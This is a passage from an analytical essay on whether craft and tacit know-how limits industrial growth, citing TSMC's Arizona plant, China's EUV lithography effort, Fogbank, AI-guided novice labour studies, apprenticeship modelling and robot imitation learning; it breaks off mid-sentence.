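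But the steel plants are an imperfect test of whether know-how travels only with people. The Soviet experts brought technical data and product designs, gave lectures in mathematics and chemistry, and took their materials with them when they left, so a plant that didn't get the experts also went without some documents. Much of what they taught could have gone into a manual. They showed one group of engineers how to sample molten metal systematically, which cut the time for a chemical check from 50 minutes to two. They taught the outgoing shift to inspect the machines before handing them over. In Collins's terms, most of this was relational knowledge, which people could have written down or asked about.

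Surprisingly, plants without training didn't pick up such methods from trained plants over the next 40 years. One reason may be that they had little need to. Inefficient French cotton mills closed and better ones replaced them, but all 304 Chinese plants were still open in 2000. Trained staff were also scarce, and Giorcelli and Li found little sign that the government moved them between plants. Know-how spread further where managers had a reason to share it. Trained plants ran courses for the firms that supplied them or bought their steel, and the productivity of those firms rose 19% above that of similar firms linked to plants with machinery alone. The 40-year gap therefore probably overstates how long know-how would stay within the firms that have it in an economy where firms compete and can hire one another's workers.

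The readers also differed in education. In 1957 fewer than 35% of the engineers and technical staff in Chinese factories had studied beyond technical middle school. By the 1890s some Japanese cotton mills employed college-educated engineers, and these mills were more productive than the rest. A spinning manual is much more useful to a manager who can ask such an engineer what a passage means. Cotton spinning may also be easier to learn from a book than running a blast furnace, which would fit Harris's account of French metalworkers.

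Premise 3 therefore seems right about how a new industry starts in a place, but much less right about how it grows. Even capable readers usually needed help from someone who had done the work before, and chipmakers today still send experienced staff to their new plants abroad. But a small number of experienced people was enough. According to Soviet records, there were 5,092 technical personnel in China between 1952 and 1959, fewer than one for every thousand workers in the 156 Projects. Once they had trained others, local schools could take over, and in Japan, people who had never met a foreign engineer could learn from books.

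In Japan, the industries with the most to learn from Britain had a clear lead 33 years after the country's first English dictionary. Japan spent much of that time inventing words, translating books and teaching people to read them. Software can now translate a manual in minutes, so a country starting today would save most of the time Japan spent on this work. It would still have to find teachers like Dyer and the Soviet experts and give them several years with their students.

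## Where production depends on unwritten know-how today

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, relied on experienced teachers when it built its first plant in Arizona, much as China's steel industry had in the 1950s. In July 2023 it postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025 because too few local workers had the specialised skills to install the equipment, and said it would send experienced technicians from Taiwan. The New York Times reported in August 2024 that about half of the 2,200 employees in Phoenix had come from Taiwan. TSMC had also sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for training, many for a year or more.

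### From Taiwan to Arizona

The usual measure of a chip plant's performance is its yield, the share of its chips that aren't defective. TSMC's Arizona plant began volume production at the end of 2024, and in January 2025 the company's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the plant's yield was comparable to yields at its plants in Taiwan. TSMC keeps the exact figures secret, but the Arizona plant's later results are consistent with Wei's statement. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported in July that the plant was increasing production and contributing to profits. By December it was supplying Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year for Apple* (2026).

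TSMC therefore took about two years from the arrival of the first machines in December 2022 to reproduce its methods abroad, with roughly a thousand people on site who already knew those methods. Part of that time had nothing to do with know-how. Wei has complained that every step of construction in Arizona needed a permit and that the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, has pointed to working hours. He said that if a machine breaks down at one in the morning, engineers in Taiwan will fix it by two, while American engineers will fix it the next day. That difference may exist even if both groups know equally well how to repair the machine.

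The shortage of skilled workers that TSMC announced in 2023 is hard to classify because it was partly a lack of tacit knowledge and partly an ordinary lack of trained people. Connecting chipmaking machines to their pipes and cables takes experience that few American tradespeople had, because companies had built few advanced chip plants in the United States. Workers who have fitted out one plant can use that experience at the next.

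TSMC's second Arizona plant should give a better idea of how long the know-how takes to pass on, because trained staff work next door. According to Chen, TSMC planned to start moving equipment in during the last quarter of 2026, and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that it aims to begin volume production in the second half of 2027. If TSMC meets both dates, getting from the first machines to volume production will take six to fifteen months, even though the chips are more advanced than the first plant's. Strong demand for AI chips also gives TSMC more reason to hurry than it had in 2023, so experience may not account for all of the improvement.

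TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona, so money does not seem to be holding it back. But *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push* (2026), also by Chen, found investors worried that plants abroad would reduce the company's profitability. That concern could limit how many plants TSMC builds abroad, even if every new one works perfectly.

### China's copy of an ASML machine

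Unlike TSMC, which could send its own people to Arizona, China has had to recruit people from other companies to copy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes these machines. Each one produces its light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, then focuses it with mirrors that take months to make. The United States pressed the Dutch government to block exports to China, and ASML has never sold an EUV machine there.

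Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The team included recently retired ASML engineers working under false names, and anonymous sources close to the project thought that copying ASML's machine would have been nearly impossible without them. Huawei's Richard Yu has since confirmed that China is developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026), but this doesn't establish how much the former ASML staff contributed.

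If the sources are right, this is good evidence for premise 3, that know-how passes mainly from person to person, because the team also had plenty of written material and hardware to work from. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) points out that decades of academic research on EUV are public. The team had also salvaged parts from older ASML machines. About 100 recent graduates take lithography parts apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus when they succeed.

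Help from former ASML staff wasn't enough to make China's EUV prototype perform well. Reuters' sources attributed its poor performance largely to its optics, because China has struggled to obtain anything as good as the systems made by the German company Zeiss. Zeiss's skill is probably one reason. Another is that the Zeiss subsidiary that makes EUV optics works only with ASML, which owns 24.9% of it.

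Chinese engineers have partly got round this problem in deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older generation of lithography. China's leading home-built DUV machine reportedly contains Zeiss lenses (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). Engineers who obtain such lenses benefit from the lens-maker's know-how without learning it, as long as they can keep getting them.

ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but chipmakers didn't use its machines for commercial production until 2019. Much of that time seems to have gone into finding out what worked, because ASML had nobody to copy. Chinese engineers can avoid some of its mistakes. For example, ASML tried xenon as the material for its light source before it settled on tin, and anyone can now read that tin works better.

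Low and colleagues expect China to bring EUV machines into large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s. They start from the 2025 prototype and add 12 to 14 years, a gap they take from ASML's development. The method is rough because ASML is the only company whose progress they can use. Their date is also for a much harder goal than the one in the Reuters report, which was to make working chips with the prototype. The government wanted that by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

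Low and colleagues list several obstacles that hiring more ASML engineers would not remove:

- ASML's main suppliers were already world leaders when it began work on EUV, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university research and have sold little.
- Chinese chipmakers have preferred to use ASML's machines where they can get them, so domestic machines get little testing on real production lines.
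- Export controls on other equipment make it harder to run a production line advanced enough to test an EUV machine.

Testing also involves some tacit knowledge. When a chip comes out faulty, engineers must work out whether the lithography machine or one of the many other steps caused the fault. ASML's engineers learned to do this alongside TSMC's, and a TSMC director described the two companies as "one team". A retired ASML engineer can bring only part of that shared experience to Shenzhen. But chipmakers can recruit as well. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, became a major producer after hiring Liang Mong Song, formerly of TSMC and Samsung, and engineers who came with Liang.

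In a survey published in 2021 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research institute, experts rated "talent with technical know-how" as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. This seems to support the argument from tacit knowledge more strongly, but the survey had only seven respondents, and the phrase covers anyone with the right training, whether or not their knowledge could go in a textbook.

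Reports from 2026 are consistent with a forecast of slow progress. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese lithography firms were aiming to make five DUV machines a year, while ASML makes about 130. In October a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a new EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that the light source fell far short of what a chip plant needs, and that experts doubted China could build a viable machine within a decade.

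### Fogbank and the knowledge that nobody had

Recruiting former employees works only while they are still available. In the 1970s and 1980s a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made a secret material, codenamed Fogbank, for American nuclear warheads. Years after production ended, the government decided to refurbish some of the warheads and needed more Fogbank. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the responsible agency had kept few records of how to make it, and that almost all the staff who knew had retired or left. This helped put the refurbishment about a year behind schedule.

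Los Alamos National Laboratory later published an account of what had gone wrong. Staff at a new plant reconstructed the old process as well as they could, but the material didn't come out right. They eventually discovered that modern methods were removing an impurity the product needed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, just as the builders of early TEA lasers hadn't known that the short electrical lead did. The workers could probably have gone on making good Fogbank in the old plant, but they couldn't have told their successors what was missing.

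The Fogbank case supports the claim that a working factory can depend on things that neither its documents nor its staff can explain. It is weaker evidence about how long it takes to recover lost know-how, because secrecy limited who could help and the agency also had to build a new plant. ASML and TSMC have never stopped production long enough to lose their know-how.

### Electricians and transformers

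The shortage of electricians for American data centres looks mostly like an ordinary shortage of trained people. An electrician usually spends four or five years as an apprentice. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 81,000 openings for electricians a year between 2024 and 2034, many of them to replace people who retire or change jobs. Finding an intermittent fault in an old building may take judgement that no wiring code contains, but a new data centre consists largely of the same few rooms repeated many times, so wiring one probably takes less of that judgement.

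Many states require a minimum number of working hours before someone can get an electrician's licence. Even if AI could teach the trade in a year, apprentices in those states would still have to work the required hours before getting a licence, unless the state changed its rules.

Data centres also need large transformers to change the voltage of electricity where they connect to the grid. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, estimated in August 2025 that American supply would fall 30% short of demand that year. In its second-quarter survey, buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station.

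Making these transformers takes craft, because manufacturers design many of them to order and workers wind the copper coils largely by hand. But a manufacturer also needs special electrical steel, which only one company makes in the United States, as well as heavy cranes and halls for high-voltage testing. After years of weak demand, manufacturers had been reluctant to pay for more capacity. In September 2025 Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million transformer factory in Virginia that should open in 2028. New winders could learn their trade during construction, so training them need not add to the delay, provided Hitachi can spare experienced winders to teach them.

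### How much could AI speed up chip production?

In an essay on an online forum, an engineer who has spent more than three years building and deploying AI in chip plants estimated the effect of these limits. If AI could suddenly do all digital office work at ten times human speed, the engineer estimated, world chip output would grow by only 8.4 to 9.1% a year over the next two or three years, up from about 7%, even with capable humanoid robots. Output of the most advanced chips would grow by 16.8 to 18.2% a year, up from 14%. After three years, total chip output would be 27 to 30% higher than at the start, compared with 23% without the AI.

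The table lists the main constraints in the essay and what kind of limit each one is.

| Constraint | The engineer's figures | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Getting EUV machines | 12–18 months from order to delivery | Suppliers' capacity, slow precision work and testing |
| Raising the yield of a new process | 1–2 years, with test runs that can take months | Knowledge that nobody has yet |
| Building a plant | 18–38 months, of which AI might save 3–6 | Physical work that has to happen in order |
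| Curing concrete and testing equipment for early failures | Weeks or months | Chemistry and physics |
| Finding technicians | 8–10 weeks' training for basic jobs, two years for a full qualification | An ordinary shortage, which AI could help to end |

None of these is mainly a matter of tacit knowledge, though the precision work may involve some. Yield comes closest. A new manufacturing process has thousands of steps, and a small change in one can cause defects hundreds of steps later. Engineers have to run real wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on, to see what goes wrong, and sometimes no sensor picks up the cause. An AI that knew everything the best engineers know would still have to run experiments, though it might need fewer. A plant that copies an established process, as TSMC's first Arizona plant did, has less to discover and benefits more from people who have run the process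 before.

The engineer admits the estimate is a guess, and the essay includes no calculation of it from the constraints. The short time frame also makes a low number likely. An advanced plant takes two to four years to build, so few plants started after the AI arrived would be producing chips within two or three years. The estimate may be about right for that period, but we can infer little from it about what would happen over ten years.

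ASML already looks able to build more machines quickly than has been assumed. In July ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 standard EUV machines. That was over 45% more than it delivered in 2025, according to statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of the company's call with investors. ASML planned to add another 30% in 2027 and was considering a further 30% in 2028, which would bring output to about 85 machines and then about 110, nearly two and a half times the 2025 figure. Hsiao (2026), in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*, reported that ASML expected to do this without building new cleanrooms.

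Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reported that, by October, ASML still expected demand for its machines to exceed planned supply in both years and was looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028. Zeiss was expanding its German factories to relieve what Li's *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* (2026) called a "critical constraint" on ASML's output. The engineer is therefore right that equipment limits chip production. But that limit moves by 30 to 45% a year in response to orders, so it is much less rigid than the essay suggests. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, and ASML already plans about a third of that increase.

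Making more machines each year can also raise growth by more than the engineer expects. Suppose chipmakers have 300 machines. Buying 30 a year would increase their stock by 10% in the first year, and buying 60 would increase it by 20%. If chip output depended only on the number of machines, doubling ASML's production would double the growth rate of chip output, whereas the engineer expects AI to raise that rate by 20 to 30%. The actual effect would be smaller, because chip output also depends on buildings, power and other equipment, and many chips don't need EUV.

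Robots could likewise do more than the essay assumes. The engineer mostly considers them as replacements for the technicians who repair machines in existing plants, where nearly everything else is already automated. A robot that mistook one seal for another could cause enormous losses, so it is reasonable to expect a delay of months while chipmakers test them. But robots able to do such delicate repairs could presumably also help build plants and make parts for ASML's suppliers, which would ease the constraints the engineer considers most important.

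If those constraints did ease, experienced people could become the scarcer input. The engineer's training times apply to new technicians, who still need someone to show them how a particular plant works. TSMC brought about a thousand people from Taiwan to Phoenix for its first plant there and now plans twelve, though people trained at each plant can help start the next.

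## Can AI make novices perform like skilled workers?

TSMC would have needed fewer experienced people from Taiwan if AI could have talked its American recruits through the work. That would be one way around premise 4, the claim that AI can neither acquire craft know-how nor replace it quickly. The novice would do the physical work while an AI system gave instructions moment by moment. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, call this AI-directed human labour and estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold. It needs little more than phones with cameras and microphones, so it could in principle spread long before there are enough robots to do the work.

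### A bearing, a camera and an earpiece

Suppose a factory sends a warehouse worker who has never repaired anything to change a worn bearing in a pump. The worker wears a camera and an earpiece, and an AI system repeats the same few steps until the pump runs:

1. The camera and microphone pick up what the worker is doing.
2. The system works out how far the job has got: the guard is off, but the old bearing is still on the shaft.
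3. It chooses the next instruction and speaks it.
4. The worker carries out the instruction.
5. The system checks the result and, if something is wrong, says how to put it right.

Somatic knowledge, which is held in the body, limits how well a novice can carry out AI instructions. Someone told to tap a new bearing on squarely may understand the instruction and still knock it on crooked. It also limits what the AI can detect before giving advice, because a fitter can feel through the spanner that a bolt is about to shear, and a camera can't. A spanner that measures force would solve that problem, but the novice would still need practice to develop a steady hand. Spoken instructions are also too slow for some work, such as welding, where the molten metal has already moved by the time the welder hears "move left a little".

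Relational knowledge, which people could share but haven't, matters when the system chooses an instruction. If someone once repaired this pump with a bolt that unscrews clockwise, the system will give the usual instruction to turn it counterclockwise, and the worker will tighten it. But this should happen only once, because the system could record the odd bolt and warn everyone who later works on the pump, which many fitters would not do.

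Collective knowledge matters when the system checks the result. The repaired pump may hum slightly, and whether that is acceptable depends on what people in the plant are used to and how they plan to use it.

AI direction should therefore work best on jobs made up of many steps that are each easy for an untrained person, such as swapping modules or wiring many identical rooms. It should work worst where the skill lies in continuously controlling a tool.

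### Guidance from current systems

Researchers have begun to test AI systems as coaches, mostly on household tasks. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,458 videos of activities such as cooking and exercise, with almost 48,000 examples of instructions, feedback and corrections, for training and testing such systems. *LifeEval* (2026) tested AI models on first-person video and found large gaps in their ability to give reliable help in real time.

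The most informative test is by Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FLUID*. They used 115 recorded sessions in which a human instructor watched through a learner's camera and talked the learner through a task such as making coffee. For each piece of help the learner needed, the researchers marked the period in which it would have been useful. They then played the recordings to five AI systems and scored each system's help from 0 to 1, with 0 for help that was missing, wrong or outside that period.

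No system averaged more than 0.07 on help that the learner hadn't asked for, while the human instructors averaged about 0.9. The systems did worst when the learner had made a mistake or got stuck, which is when a novice most needs help. Direct questions were easier, but Zhao and colleagues' own system still scored only 0.21 on them in one set of recordings and 0.06 in the other.

Much of the difficulty was knowing when to speak. In one set of recordings, where learners had seen the recipe beforehand, instructors said nothing after about 70% of completed steps. In the other, where learners depended on the instructor, the figure was 22%. A version of Zhao and colleagues' system with fewer restraints spoke about fifteen times a minute and gave more of the necessary help, but over 60% of what it said was repetition. When the researchers told Google's Gemini 3.8 Live exactly when to speak, its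 score for unrequested help rose from 0.06 to 0.26. When they also told it what had just happened, the score rose to 0.35, but it still usually failed to give the right help in time.

The comparison favors the human instructors because Zhao and colleagues based the scoring on what those instructors had said. A system that gave different but equally good advice could lose marks. The systems also never spoke to a live learner, who might have asked them to explain. But the gap between 0.07 and 0.9 is too large for these problems to explain fully.

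The recordings also give some reason for optimism about using AI to direct people. The human instructors could see only what the camera showed and could help only by talking, yet they guided people successfully. So a camera and a voice are enough for tasks like these. What current systems lack is the instructor's judgement, which is a cognitive skill, and AI has been improving quickly at cognitive skills.

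It is less clear how far good instruction would get a novice in a skilled trade. Telephone calls helped physicists build TEA lasers, but those physicists already knew how to build equipment. The people advising them also had first-hand experience, which an AI system would have to get from somewhere.

### From customer service to the laboratory

The best-known experiment on AI advice at work took place in customer service, which involves no physical skill. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents at a software company that gave an AI assistant to different groups at different times. The assistant read the agent's text conversation with a customer and suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled improved by about 30%, and the most skilled hardly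 at all. New agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with six months' experience without it.

The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents, so it seems to have passed on some of what they did without anyone having to explain it. The pattern also fits theoretical work by Talamàs and the economist Enrique Ide, in which AI that only advises people helps the least skilled most, while AI that works on its own helps the most skilled.

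Customer service is an easy case, however. Everything the assistant needed was in the text, and the agent could carry out its advice by typing or pasting. The company also had a huge number of recorded conversations to learn from, while a pump repair usually leaves no such record.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much closer test of physical work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five biology tasks over eight weeks. The participants' only training was in safety and how to use AI. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

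Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group finished the three core tasks, a difference no larger than chance would produce. Experts and professional forecasters had predicted 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group, so they overestimated both what novices could do and how much AI would help them.

The other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. They estimated from all the tasks combined that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

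So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result does not rule out a modest benefit or even a fairly large one.

The results of the cell-growing task also cast some doubt on premise 3, that know-how passes mainly from person to person. Experts had expected novices to struggle with the task, because people normally learn from a mentor how to keep cells free of contamination and judge their health by eye. More than half of the internet group managed it with no mentor and no AI. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that seeing a technique may teach it better than reading about it. Some of this know-how, then, was available on video, though not in words.

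The novices' lack of tacit knowledge was one obstacle, and bad advice was another. In one of the harder tasks, the AI models often recommended the wrong materials, and the novices couldn't tell. An expert would have caught many of these mistakes. People can write down which materials to use, so better models should help with this more quickly than with hand skills.

The AI group used chatbots, so the study didn't test AI direction as Davidson and Hadshar describe it. Participants had to notice a problem, describe it and ask about it, and 40% never uploaded a picture. A system that watched through a camera could have pointed out mistakes that participants missed, if it were much better at this than the systems Zhao and colleagues tested. The chatbots' models also date from the summer of 2025 and are now well behind the best.

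### Gloves, clean rooms and rats

Skilled people have their own reasons for not taking instructions from AI. For *Beyond the Desk* (2026), Hou, Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, most of them at their workplaces, who do hands-on work in laboratories or outdoors. Almost all used AI for programming, writing or planning, but few used it while working with their hands.

Some of the obstacles had nothing to do with know-how. Scientists who made fuel capsules for nuclear fusion couldn't take a phone, or even a paper notebook, into their clean room. A neuroscientist kept phones and laptops out of the experiment room because their signals might interfere with recordings from rats' brains. Others wore gloves or had sand all over their hands. An employer could remove many of these obstacles by installing suitable screens and microphones.

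The damage caused by mistakes is harder to remove. The neuroscientist spends months training a rat and building its implant, then eight hours or more in surgery, and one piece of bad advice could waste all of it. In such work, advice that is right 95% of the time may be worse than none unless the recipient can recognise the other 5%, which skilled workers often can but novices can't. AI direction may therefore spread first in work where mistakes do little damage, but much of the scarcest craft work is scarce partly because mistakes in it do a lot of damage.

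Tacit knowledge was also an obstacle. One researcher couldn't get useful advice from ChatGPT about a faulty robot because she couldn't describe how it was moving. That problem looks temporary, since a video could show the movement. Another scientist said there was no clear right answer to whether a measurement was good enough, which is closer to Collins's collective knowledge.

Several of the scientists wanted AI to pass on relational tacit knowledge. A biochemist imagined a system that would notice a mistake at one step of a procedure and warn the next person to reach that step. One scientist said an assistant that kept pointing out omissions "would drive me nuts", and most preferred a system that stayed quiet until they asked or were about to make a serious error.

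The interviews are weak evidence about what AI can do. Hou and colleagues spoke to only 12 people, didn't watch them work and didn't test any system with them. The scientists were also experts, or becoming experts, and mostly had chatbots in mind. A warehouse worker sent to repair a pump might welcome constant instructions that would frustrate an experienced scientist. But the interviews suggest that some people will be more willing than others to follow such a system, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the speed of AI direction depends on how adaptable people are.

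### Where the tenfold estimate comes from

Davidson and Hadshar get their figure by multiplying three gains: about 2x from more productive workers, 3x from better-run firms and 2x from more people doing manual work. The product is 12x, which they round to 10x. They present it as part of a rough research note and say they are uncertain about every part of it.

The figure for workers is based on differences in output between people doing the same job in the same firm. Davidson and Hadshar cite research on mostly manual jobs in which a worker one standard deviation above average produces about 1.2 times as much as the average worker. A worker three standard deviations above average would produce 1.6 times as much, though another study suggests 1.9. If output follows a bell curve, only about one worker in 740 is that productive. To double output, AI would have to raise the average worker to roughly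 that level, or make everyone better than today's best.

Instruction can close only the part of the gap between novices and skilled workers that comes from knowing what to do. A bricklayer may be fast because of a good method, which AI could teach, or because of strength, stamina and twenty years of practice. Effort matters too, and some workers may resent constant monitoring enough to slow down. Davidson and Hadshar mention that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, but this range is weak evidence of differences in skill, because pay also depends on the region and on how unpleasant the work is.

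The figure for firms comes from studies of how much productivity varies between them. Raising a firm's productivity by two standard deviations would multiply it by between 1.7 and 3.7. Davidson and Hadshar use two standard deviations rather than three because AI can improve planning quickly but can't quickly replace old equipment. This adjustment is sensible but may be too small. The best firms may also have better sites, better suppliers or products that sell for higher prices, and not every firm can have those. They may have better workers too, in which case the estimate counts some of the same skill twice.

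Good organisation can also take a long time to pay off. In the Chinese steel plants, the gains from Soviet training took decades to build up. An AI system should do better than the Soviet experts because it could advise every plant at once and indefinitely. But it would have to do vastly better to triple output within a few years.

Davidson and Hadshar give no source for the final doubling, which they attribute to office workers moving into manual work once AI does their old jobs. There are enough people to do this, but a second shift can use the same machines only where they were idle. Elsewhere, twice as many workers have to share the same tools. In a standard textbook formula where labour receives 60% of income, doubling the number of workers without adding machinery multiplies output by about 1.5 (2 to the power of 0.6).

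The table shows how much these doubts could matter. The right-hand column assumes, only for illustration, that AI closes half the gap between average and excellent workers and half the gap between average and excellent firms, and brings in twice as many workers with no more machinery.

| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar | With more cautious assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.5 |
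| Better-run firms | 3 | 2 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total | 12, rounded to 10 | 4.5 |

Even 4.5 would be an extraordinary gain, far larger than any shown in experiments so far. The customer-service assistant raised output by 15%, in work that suited it well. Davidson and Hadshar are considering far more capable AI, so the weaknesses of current systems don't refute their estimate. But better AI won't give a novice a steady hand or increase the number of machines.

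The estimate also covers total output, whereas the argument from tacit knowledge is about particular scarce skills. In the mill town, making the weavers twice as fast would not help with the looms waiting for a fitter. AI direction would remove that bottleneck only if it let a weaver do a fitter's work or let one fitter look after many more looms. The second seems easier. A fitter could watch several novices through their cameras while an AI system handled the routine steps and called for help with the rest.

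### Who trains the next experts?

AI could also reduce the supply of skill by taking over the work that trainees learn from. A master has less reason to take an apprentice if a machine does routine jobs such as sweeping the workshop.

A simple economic model shows how this could slow growth even if every trainee still finds a job. In the model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each expert needs several routine tasks done, uses machines for some of them and hires novices for the rest. A novice who works beside an expert becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Because each expert takes more than one novice, there are only enough novices for the best experts, so each generation learns from the top of the one before. If each expert takes n novices, output grows from one generation to the next by a factor of

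n^θ,

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when exceptional experts are more common.

If machines take over more of the routine tasks, output rises at once because they do those tasks better. But the best experts then need fewer novices, so some novices have to learn from less skilled experts and have less skill to pass on when they later train others. The best experts don't take this loss into account. Novices would pay for a place with them, but they have no savings, can't borrow against skills that nobody can verify, and can offer only their labour, which is now worth less.

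With 1.7 novices per expert and θ at 0.5, output grows by about 30% per generation. If machines take over enough work to leave 1.2 novices per expert, and do that work twice as well as novices, output immediately jumps by 68%, but growth then falls to about 10% per generation. After three generations, output is the same as it would have been without the machines, and after four it is 16% lower. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of its size.

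The result depends on several assumptions. If the machines save experts enough time to run more projects, the best experts may take on more novices, and growth speeds up. Automating chores that teach novices nothing does no harm. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI itself teaches. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found some evidence that it can. When the AI assistant broke down, agents who had been using it still did better than they had before they got it.

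There are early signs that AI is displacing junior workers, at least in offices. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found that firms adopting generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment didn't change. Nobody has yet tracked whether the displaced juniors ended up with worse mentors. Factories may be different. De Souza (2025) found that in Brazil AI seemed to displace young administrative workers but help young production workers.

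AI-directed labour would give novices more work rather than less, but it might take away the skilled person beside them. A plant that can send a warehouse worker with an earpiece to change a bearing has less need of an apprentice, and the fitter who would have trained one handles only the difficult repairs. If AI can handle only the easier half of a trade, fewer people will learn that half from a fitter, and even fewer will go on to learn the rest.

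## Can machines learn a craft themselves?

A lack of new fitters would hurt factories less if machines could do the fitters' work. Premise 4 is that AI cannot acquire such know-how quickly. A machine might acquire it by copying skilled people or by practising, or engineers might redesign products so that nobody needs it. AI systems have also already been trained on the manuals, and some engineers have tested how much that helps them do the work.

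### Planning how to make a brass part

In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, Karvonen (2025) asked the leading models of April 2025 to plan how to machine a small brass part on a mill and a lathe. Karvonen, who has worked in AI research and machined prototype parts for rocket engines, thought most machinists would find the job routine.

Most of the models couldn't describe the part correctly from pictures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the main features in about one attempt in four, but its plans still wouldn't have worked. It often proposed clamping one end of the part, machining some features and then turning the clamp to drill a hole across the part, even though the clamp covered the end where the hole had to go.

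The part was also more than ten times as long as it was wide, so a cutting tool could easily bend it or make it vibrate. Gemini overlooked this. When Karvonen asked about vibration, it suggested supporting the far end, a textbook remedy that can bow a thin piece of soft brass. Machinists learn a better method from mentors. They start with a bar about four times as thick as the finished part and cut it to size in one deep pass, so the thick metal supports the part during the cut. This contradicts the usual advice to take several light cuts.

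Karvonen blames missing data, because machinists find it quicker to teach such details in person than to write them down. But the thick-bar method is what Collins calls relational knowledge, which can be written down even if it usually isn't. Karvonen explained it in a paragraph, which later models can read.

*Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts* describes a later test, in which a mechanical engineer gave newer models drawings of two parts to make on a lathe. The models usually put the operations in the right order, and they always rejected a metal bar that was big enough for the part but left too little for the lathe to grip. However, their plans sometimes left the part unsupported, and no model produced a workable plan for the harder part. Asking the models to check their work didn't help.

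*MillBill* (2026) comes closest to a rerun with current models. Its researchers gave each AI system computer models of 100 parts from a public design library and of the raw metal for each part. The systems wrote programs for a milling machine, and the researchers simulated the cutting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got an average of 94.3% of a part's surface to within a tenth of a millimetre of the design, compared with 83.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

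These models handle shapes much better than the models Karvonen tested, though a computer model of a part is probably easier to interpret than a picture. But a part with 5% of its surface in the wrong place is usually scrap. The simulation also ignores clamping and vibration, which spoiled Gemini's plans, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra could make Karvonen's brass part.

### Copying skilled people

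Imitation learning could give a machine what the manuals leave out. While an operator steers a robot through a task, such as pushing a shaft into a hole, a computer saves what the robot's cameras see and what the operator makes the robot do, many times a second. If o is what the cameras saw, a is what the operator did and f(o) is a neural network's prediction of a, training adjusts the network to make the total of

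‖f(o) − a‖²

over all the recordings as small as possible.

Recording demonstrations of simple tasks takes fairly little labour. In *Zetta-RSR* (2026), two operators recorded 600 demonstrations in four working days, or about six minutes of labour per demonstration, including preparation and breaks. Models already trained on a lot of other data need fewer demonstrations. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) started with a model trained on human videos and 250 hours of robot data, then used 50 demonstrations for each ordinary task and 200 for each harder one.

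Imitation fails when the robot meets a situation that no recording covers. If every demonstration shows the shaft going in straight, a robot that tilts it slightly has no example of how to recover, so it may tilt it further. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. Engineers reduce the problem by letting the robot work until it goes wrong, having an operator take over, and adding the operator's correction to the training data.

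Video of people at work is much more plentiful than recordings of robots. For *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected over 104,000 hours of first-person video from homes, businesses and industry. They discarded about half, including clips in which the hands were out of view or idle.

To train a robot on the rest, they described each hand at each moment with eight numbers. Three give its position, four give its orientation, and one says how far open it is. They calculated the last number, for most of the smaller collections, from the distance d between thumb and forefinger:

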